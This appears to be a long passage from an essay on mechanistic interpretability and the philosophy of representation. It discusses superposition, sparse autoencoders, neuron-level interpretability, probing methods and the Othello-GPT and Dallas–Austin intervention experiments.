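Dennett's 1989 essay also describes a network in which a part seems to have an obvious name. Someone uses statistical analysis to find a unit in the middle of the network that is always on when the subject is dogs and off, or nearly off, when it is cats. Another unit does the reverse. Many of the other units vary between strong and weak activity in a way that matches no category of interest. An observer may be tempted to call the first unit the network's symbol for dogs and to call the units that match no category noise.

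A network with its "dog" unit disabled still recognizes dogs almost as well as before, but it stops working if the "noisy" units are disabled and only the clearly labeled ones are kept. Dennett presents this as typical of such networks and doesn't cite a particular experiment.

For example, suppose 100 units are each on 60% of the time when a dog is present and 40% of the time when none is, independently of one another. If half of the inputs contain a dog, each unit carries only 0.03 bits about dogs, so on its own it looks like almost pure noise. Yet a later unit that checks whether more than half of the 100 are on will be right about 98% of the time. Removing any one of the 100 makes hardly any difference, and neither does removing a "dog" unit that has only a small influence on the later unit's output.

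The "dog" unit in Dennett's example has a location and might have a slight effect, but damaging it does not impair dog recognition in particular. The label accurately describes what the unit correlates with but greatly overstates what it does. The network might still have a part that recognizes dogs, made up of many units that each look unimportant when examined alone.

Dennett connects this with two ways of organizing homunculi. In a program designed from the top down, the designer first identifies the jobs and then fills each one, so no part is idle. He credits Douglas Hofstadter with observing that such systems are too efficient to be biologically plausible, since designing them requires detailed knowledge of the problems ahead. Evolution and learning are more like an organizer who gives a crowd of volunteers whatever work seems worth doing, so that some end up with several small jobs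 and others with none. Dennett still sees many virtues in his own picture of homunculi inside homunculi, but he expects systems of this second kind to mix interpretable and uninterpretable elements.

### Whole populations as vehicles

The philosopher Daniel Burnston thinks a similar problem affects realist theories of the brain, including Shea's. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, he criticizes a view he calls "algorithmic homuncularism". On this view, each content an algorithm uses has its own vehicle in a physically distinct part of the brain, and each step of the algorithm corresponds to one vehicle's causal effect on another. In Shea's example of the moving surface, the states for the patches' colors would be separate from those for their motions, and both would cause the states for the whole surface.

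Burnston's evidence against the view is that many neurons have mixed selectivity. Their firing depends on several things that the experimenter varies, and each explains some of the firing that the others don't, so one can't divide these neurons into some for color and others for motion. Neuroscientists have found them widely in the parts of the cortex that handle perception and planning, as well as below the cortex.

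Take just two neurons. Let c be how red an object is and m how fast it moves, and suppose the neurons' activities are

r₁ = c + m and r₂ = c − m.

Each neuron responds to both properties, so neither has a claim to stand for just one. But together they keep the two properties apart, because

c = (r₁ + r₂)/2 and m = (r₁ − r₂)/2.

If the activities are 4 and 2, the redness is 3 and the speed is 1. Destroying the first neuron leaves only c − m, which isn't enough to recover either property. Subtracting 3 from both activities removes the redness but leaves the speed unchanged, because the difference between the activities stays the same.

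Neuroscientists look for patterns in the activity of many cells by treating the activity of each recorded cell as one dimension of a space. The state of the whole population is then a point, and its activity over time is a path. One common method, principal components analysis, measures how the activities of each pair of cells vary together and uses this to find the few directions along which the population's activity varies most.

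Burnston concludes that the vehicles are patterns in the activity of the whole population, and that researchers can tell them apart by the different ways task features influence the path of that activity. He remains a realist because these patterns are physical and help explain behavior. An algorithm can also fit the population loosely if parts of the pattern correlate with the algorithm's contents, even when the algorithm's steps don't correspond to causal links between distinct vehicles.

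A realist could keep more of Shea's picture than this in the two-neuron example. A later neuron that adds the two activities would respond only to redness, so one can match a step of an algorithm to a pattern instead of a cell. Burnston doubts that one can do this when the content is in the path that a whole population's activity takes. Language models are closer to the simple case, since each layer passes its vectors to the next and researchers can change one direction at a time. But the activity of a population of cells has infinitely many directions. Principal components analysis picks those with the most variation in whatever the experimenter recorded, and the system may not use them at all.

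### Superposition

Early researchers hoped to find simpler parts of artificial networks that carry representations. Anthropic (2023) describes the plan as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, and notes that the neuron would be the most natural component. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an image recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

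The leading explanation was superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network keeps track of more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction and letting the directions overlap. It can fit three properties into two neurons, for example, with the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87),

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. If only A is present, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer that ignores negative numbers will find A and nothing else. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The later layer still gets the right answer, but the signals are only half as strong. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and the network registers nothing. Superposition therefore works best when few of the properties are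 present at a time.

Polysemanticity is what researchers observe, and superposition is only one possible cause. The two neurons that mix redness and speed are both polysemantic, but they represent only two properties, so there are no more properties than neurons. A unit may also seem polysemantic because researchers lack the concept it tracks. In the discussion of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a commenter imagines someone who has never heard of entropy and finds a unit that tracks it. The unit's activation rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the observer concludes that it is polysemantic.

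### What a sparse autoencoder does

If networks do use superposition, looking at neurons one at a time won't show which properties they track. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder to recover the overlapping directions. For an activation vector h, it computes

f = φ(Wₑh + bₑ) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

The first step turns h into a much longer list of numbers, f, and φ sets many of them to zero, for instance all the negative ones. The second step uses the list to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make ĥ close to h, with a penalty that keeps most of f at zero. The nonzero entries of f are the active features. In the triangle example, an autoencoder with one feature for each corner would rebuild h perfectly when one property is present, but only half of h when two are.

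Features are labeled last. A program collects the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and summarizes what they have in common. The feature may then get a name like "Golden Gate Bridge".

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that such a claim is directly about a second network, which researchers trained to stand in for part of the language model, and only indirectly about the model itself. The same is true of claims based on a transcoder, a similar network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. If the stand-in is inaccurate, a feature can have a clear label and a precise location in it but correspond to nothing in the model. A clear label is weak evidence in any case, since researchers can get interpretable features from untrained networks.

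### Features under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff tested whether the active features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. They used five small open models and changed sentences in three ways. For a minor paraphrase, they replaced one word with a synonym from a database; for a medium one, they replaced all the content words before the word they were studying; and for a major one, they had a language model rewrite the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 that share 15 features contain 25 different ones, so their index is 15/25 = 0.6.

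The table gives the average index across layers.

| Model | Stand-in network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
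| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, an index of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and 0.13 means four or five remained after a full rewrite. In the worst layer, the index for a full rewrite was 0.05. These figures come from adversarial tests, so they show how far the overlap can fall rather than its level for an average paraphrase. A paraphrase that the tests missed could lower the overlap further.

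Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with a request about growing a pathogen. The most active features at first concern microbial cultures, but after a small change in wording they concern workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would then let the request through.

Features that change when a sentence is paraphrased may still be real parts of the model. Ladner and Althoff point out that the model itself may process the new sentence differently, in which case an accurate stand-in should show different features. In their work, GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. Some features may also stand for particular words, and a feature for the word "doctor" should switch off when a paraphrase uses "physician" instead.

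Ladner and Althoff retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders, which partly separated instability in the model from instability caused by the autoencoder. The new version was much more accurate, with a guaranteed limit on its error that was about 90% lower. Even so, they could prove only that two or three of the top 20 features would survive every paraphrase they allowed for. They think the remaining instability probably comes from the model. The original autoencoders and transcoders also contributed. Their errors on GPT-2 grew so large in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features there mean much.

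It would help to know how much the features change in the other 79% of cases, where the prediction stays the same. A large change there would count against the features, though not conclusively, because a model can reach the same prediction in more than one way.

### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are understandable after all, which would make sparse autoencoders less necessary. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", so a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. His preliminary estimate is that about 90% of poles in the open language model Qwen3-32B do mainly one job, though many also respond to a few things close to that job. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and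 he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Cammarata helped discover the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, he now says that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share. He also retrained Inception v1 with later design improvements. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data.

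He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If networks use superposition when they lack space, the small versions should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. This is good evidence about Inception v1, but a network that recognizes images may have much less to keep track of than a language model.

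According to Cammarata, most neurons in language models that seem to detect a mixture of unrelated things started by detecting one thing and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated triggers.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This could count as one job with offshoots or as several, depending partly on how weak an activation one is willing to ignore. *NeuronScope* (2026) warns that researchers who insist on one description for each neuron end up with vague descriptions that miss what activates it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly tied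 to a concept are consistently polysemantic, but that different concepts tend to activate a neuron to different degrees, with little overlap. So a neuron could have one job when it is highly active and others when it is less active, and Cammarata looks mainly at high activations.

### What a neuron contributes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) avoids part of this problem by looking at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. An active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the vector that passes from layer to layer. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of a Llama model, for example, is active for a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description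 of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They counted cases, not neurons, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single function. It supports Cammarata's view that researchers have overestimated how tangled neurons are. The "John" neuron is a good example of a part with a describable function, although that name would be wishful if it suggested that the neuron stores any knowledge about the apostle.

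They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So Dennett was right that damaging a single unit with a fitting label may do little harm. But while the other units in his example looked like noise, the other neurons involved here generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable in each of them.

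Single neurons can also have substantial effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then steered models with the vectors those neurons add. This worked about as well as methods that need training. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but better than a keyword search.

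### How many parts there are

In November, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others published more detailed measurements of a model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). When they set the weakest 92.2% of the studied neuron activations to zero for each token, the model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what makes each neuron active and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

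They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in a way McDermott might have approved of. Another model, given only the description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This was an easy test, because the alternative was random text, and even a vague description can distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones. A harder test used the descriptions to predict a neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted the predicted activations, they repaired 73% of the damage that this method could have repaired. The result applies to high activations, which Tigges and colleagues found account for most of a neuron's influence.

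These results make neurons good candidates for real parts, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those in terms of autoencoder features. But a sparse explanation can still involve a great many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

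Nobody can follow an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if each is labeled accurately. This may be why reactions to Cammarata's essay differed so much. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't necessarily conflict, since someone can know the job of almost every employee in a company without knowing how the company reached a decision.

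Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on complete explanations of this kind. It used to aim mainly at decomposing models into interpretable components, but now gives priority to describing models at several levels of abstraction and to work that can soon help with safety (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The reasons are largely practical, so the change is not evidence that the components aren't real.

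Neurons have one clear advantage over autoencoder features as vehicles of representation, because they are part of the model and not of a stand-in. Reading them directly avoids the errors that Ladner and Althoff found in stand-in networks, but it doesn't remove the model's own sensitivity to wording. If a synonym changes how GPT-2 processes a sentence, it will change the neurons' activations too.

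### Do experts have expertise?

In some language models, engineers build in separate modules and give them a name before training starts. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A component called the router gives each expert a score for the current token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If E₁(h), E₂(h) and so on are the experts' outputs and g₁, g₂ and so on are weights based on the scores, the layer computes

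MLP(h) = g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + …,

where g is zero for every expert that the router did not choose. This saves computation, because most experts do nothing for any given token.

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model easily meets two of the requirements for a real part. It has its own weights, so anyone can locate it, and it affects the output whenever the router selects it. The name "expert" also suggests a specialty, but an expert may not have one. Training optimizes the model to predict text, and nothing in the training objective assigns medicine to one expert and law to another.

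The neurons inside experts look specialized only when they are measured on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. According to inneratom-ai, their strongest activations then fall on an unusually small number of different tokens. This selectivity could come from the router's choice of tokens, so it doesn't show that an expert's neurons are better suited to those tokens than the neurons in other experts.

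To find out how much the sorting contributes, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method that groups similar items without using the router. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups as on the router's. So in those two models, much of the apparent specialization comes from the narrow range of tokens in each group. "This expert handles punctuation" might then be a fair summary of what the router and the expert do together, but weak evidence about the expert itself.

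The finding may not extend to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, which is also a mixture of experts. inneratom-ai did not run the check on that model and notes that the router's choice of expert there depends much less on the token. The experts might specialize in something else, such as the subject of the passage, or hardly specialize at all.

That model also has a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched when they removed weak activations. When inneratom-ai included it and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within the same limit, compared with the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept.

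Researchers could test this directly by disabling one expert and seeing what the model can no longer do. If the model got worse at chemistry and hardly worse at anything else, and disabling other experts did not have this effect, "the chemistry expert" would be a good name. Small losses on all tasks would suggest that the expert is only a share of the layer's capacity. The shared expert complicates the test because it might make up for some of the damage. Researchers could also force the router to send chemistry tokens to a different expert. If the predictions were just as good, the specialty would lie in how the router sorts tokens, not in the expert.

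## Whether the system uses the information that researchers find in it

Disabling an expert or a neuron can show which abilities a model loses without it, but not what that component's activations represent. Researchers usually start investigating what they represent with a probe, but even a successful probe can be misleading.

Suppose a network receives the moves of a board game, and a probe can predict the position of every piece from the network's activations. The activations may contain little more than the list of moves, and the probe may have learned the rules and computed the position itself. Or the network may have computed the position, but nothing in its later layers depends on it. In both cases, the probe succeeds even though the network does not use a representation of the board to choose its next move.

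### Probes that learn the task themselves

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to give each word in a text one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "singular noun", using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task with the same words and tags, but assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appears. Nothing in a language model's training would teach it these random tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

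| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes scored equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as easily, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo.

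Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks most interesting. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. That helps with real tags too, because a probe that always labels "cat" a noun will usually be right.

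This points to a weakness in the method. The activations identify the word, and the word determines its random tag, so the activations contribute to success on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method for a related reason. Its new kind of probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite.

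Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts which states from a model's written-out reasoning will restore the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well only by detecting how early a state occurs. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

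### Harding's three criteria

Even a selective probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions for representation that many philosophers accept and turns each into an experiment. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information to perform its task, and an activation could misrepresent the property. The first two conditions resemble Yetman's, and the third adds the possibility of error.

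**Information.** Researchers train a probe and test it on new inputs. If the property has entropy H(Z) and the probe's average loss is L bits, the activations h carry at least this much information:

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If half of all subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the internal states carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is plural.

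**Use.** The test is the one that researchers used for grammatical number: erase the information, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways they might. An edit that turns h into a(h) has to meet two requirements:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for every plausible probe g for the property, and

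D(k(h) ‖ k(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every plausible probe k for any other property.

The first line requires the edit to make probes for the property less certain. For example, if the probability a probe gives to "plural" falls from 99% to 50%, the probe's entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. In the second line, D measures how much a probe's probabilities change, and it should be small for probes for other properties.

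The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses grammatical number, removing that information should bring both close to 50%. If the edited model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the edit has disturbed the tense and left the information about number in place.

Removing one property without changing others is hard. Suppose grammatical number lies along the direction (1, 0) and some other property of the sentence along (0.6, 0.8). The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto the second direction. Deleting grammatical number turns the activation into (0, 1), and the projection falls to 0.8. If the model now chooses the wrong verb, the cause may be the damage to the other property. Harding recommends checking the edit with probes for many other properties and comparing it with random edits of the same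 size.

An edit may also remove too little. If the network stores number along two directions and researchers delete one, later layers can use the other. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. Researchers can check for what remains by training a new probe on the edited activations. One method that Harding discusses repeats the deletion and retraining until no linear probe can find the information, although a nonlinear probe sometimes still can.

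**Misrepresentation.** Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, again without changing other properties. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word.

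Harding regards these tests as ideals that real experiments approximate. No one can check every property or every plausible probe, so the evidence that a state represents something comes in degrees.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment on whether a network uses a representation involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

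Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network was trained only to predict the next move. Its input did not indicate that the tokens stood for squares, that there was a board or that discs had colors. After training, its top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time, compared with 6.71% for an untrained network.

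To test whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree. This copy's top prediction was still legal 99.98% of the time, so memorized sequences can't explain the performance.

They then trained a small nonlinear network as a probe to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The untrained network also carries some information about the moves, so this comparison is good evidence that the probe's accuracy comes mostly from what the network learned in training, not from the probe computing the board itself.

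To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe assigned that square a different color. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also take in unedited information from earlier moves. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If the legal moves are C4, D3 and F5 and the network's top three predictions are C4, D3 and E6, it has made two errors, because it included E6 and missed F5.

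When scored against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Li and colleagues also tested boards that no legal game can produce, and there the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network's predicted moves almost always followed the rules for these boards, even though its training included no games that led to them.

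This test partly meets Harding's requirement that an edit leave other information unchanged. Most legal moves don't depend on the edited square, and if the edit had scrambled the network's information about the rest of the board, the network would have gotten many of these moves wrong.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues found that linear probes did badly, with errors above 20%, and concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that Li and colleagues had probed for the wrong property. Linear probes reached about 75% accuracy when classifying squares as black, white or empty, but 99.6% when classifying discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

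It is easy to see why such a code would defeat a linear probe for color. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m and t are equal. A linear probe computes

w₁m + w₂t + b

and answers "black" if the result is positive. To be right about black discs, it needs w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b both to be positive, and adding them shows that b must be positive. To be right about white discs, it needs w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b both to be negative, so b must be negative. No choice of weights can do both.

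The simpler code is also easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The nonlinear probe had predicted colors very well, and edits based on it worked. Yet "this disc is black" was not the best description of what the network tracked. A network that only has to find legal moves does not need to track color, since the rules are the same for both players.

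### One board or many local rules

The experiments so far show that Othello-GPT has states for individual squares and that its moves depend on them. They don't establish how the model computes those states or whether it always relies on them.

Some of OthelloGPT's neurons follow very local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that earlier researchers had found. If someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron pushes the states for B4, C4 and D4 toward "the opponent's". This neuron handles one small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it everywhere.

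Singh and colleagues looked for more such rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from a short series of questions about the board. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained over 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons for a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. For squares away from the center, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but the network can usually still predict the move without them.

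A network that uses local rules could still represent the board. The neuron for A4 changes the states of three squares, and neurons in later layers use the states of squares to find legal moves. The states connect two sets of rules, much as the evaluator's score connects the parts of a chess program. But the rules are evidence against the idea that the network contains a compact statement of how Othello works.

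Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network sometimes identifies legal moves without using its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the whole board, and this became more common toward the end. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. But edits to the board representation still worked in endgames, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both methods.

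How well the board explains a network's behavior also depends on its training. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven different language models trained on Othello learned the board layout. But a network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games, of which there were only about 140,000, chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on such games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board, which a network relying only on the board could not do.

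Cao and colleagues also trained probes to tell legal moves from illegal ones and to identify which rule an illegal move breaks. The probes work well, but the researchers have not yet tested whether these states cause anything. So we know that this information is in the network, but not whether the network uses it.

### Two games in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) made a more demanding set of edits in *MetaOthello*. They trained networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. Vectors from one game's probes changed the networks' internal board state in the other game almost as effectively as that game's own vectors, so the networks use largely the same states for both.

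Another pair of games had identical rules, but Chawla and colleagues scrambled the tokens of one, so that the same token stood for different squares. The two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 would mean identical. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity was 0.98, while random directions reached only 0.68. When the researchers gave the network ordinary games and rotated its activations at one layer, it predicted the right moves for the scrambled game almost perfectly. This worked at every layer except the last, which is evidence that later layers can use the arrangement of the states and don't depend on which tokens produced it.

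The network also has to determine which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 and changed its activations during openings that are legal in both games. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% normally went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the circuit toward ordinary Othello raised that share to 68%, and pushing it toward the other game reduced it to 1%. Doing the same to another part of layer 5 had no effect, which makes it unlikely that any sufficiently large disturbance would have produced the result.

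Removing the circuit only slightly lowered the total probability of legal moves, from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability of moves that are legal only in the *wrong* game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have concluded that the network makes little use of the circuit. These results are for small networks and for games whose rules determine every legal move, and nobody has a similarly complete list of right answers for ordinary text.

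### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar test on a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by using a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, or by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas.

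The researchers first built a replacement model, in which the features of a kind of transcoder replace the MLPs. For a given prompt, they added corrections for the transcoder's errors and copied the original model's attention patterns. They then drew a graph of how the features affect one another. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to features that promote "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step path through Texas.

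The graph is evidence about the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the research, the researchers also replaced the state for "antonym" with one for "synonym", and the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little".

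The swap is the most convincing part of the Dallas case. Suppressing the Texas features could have ruined the answer for many reasons. But if those features only passed along "say Austin", replacing them with another state's features would not have produced that state's capital. The swap also worked despite the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers still relied on features from the transcoder, even when they edited the original model. Places that aren't US states, such as the Byzantine Empire, needed stronger edits, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a process that normally identifies a US state. Harding points out that when researchers copy an internal state from another input, they assume that it represents that input correctly. Here the assumption is reasonable, since the model answers the Oakland question correctly.

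### When an edit creates the effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how editing a model's internal state can change its output in the expected way even when the model doesn't normally use that state.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first matches some property, but later layers ignore it. The second has a strong effect on the output but is zero for all ordinary inputs. Input A gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0). A researcher looks for a direction that tells A from B and affects the output, and finds (0.71, 0.71). The projection is 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B. To give A the same projection as B, the researcher subtracts 1.41 times the direction:

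(1, 0) − 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, −1).

The second coordinate is now −1, and the output changes only because the edit has opened a pathway that was inactive for both inputs. The change could be mistaken for evidence that the model reads the property from this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2, on a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction changes the output most, because they are then likely to find directions like this one. A good check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read. That part has no effect of its own, so if the edit stops working without it, the result was an illusion. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that some good explanations would also count as illusions under this definition.

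Very strong edits raise a similar doubt. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers held Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge. The paper takes this to show that the system actively exploits the feature. But the feature never reaches that level without intervention, so the experiment shows what the feature can do but is much weaker evidence of what it normally does.

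The Othello results are harder to attribute to an inactive pathway, because Nanda and colleagues trained their probes to predict the board and did not search for directions that would change the moves. An inactive pathway would also be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves for each edited board by chance.

### Orbits without Newton

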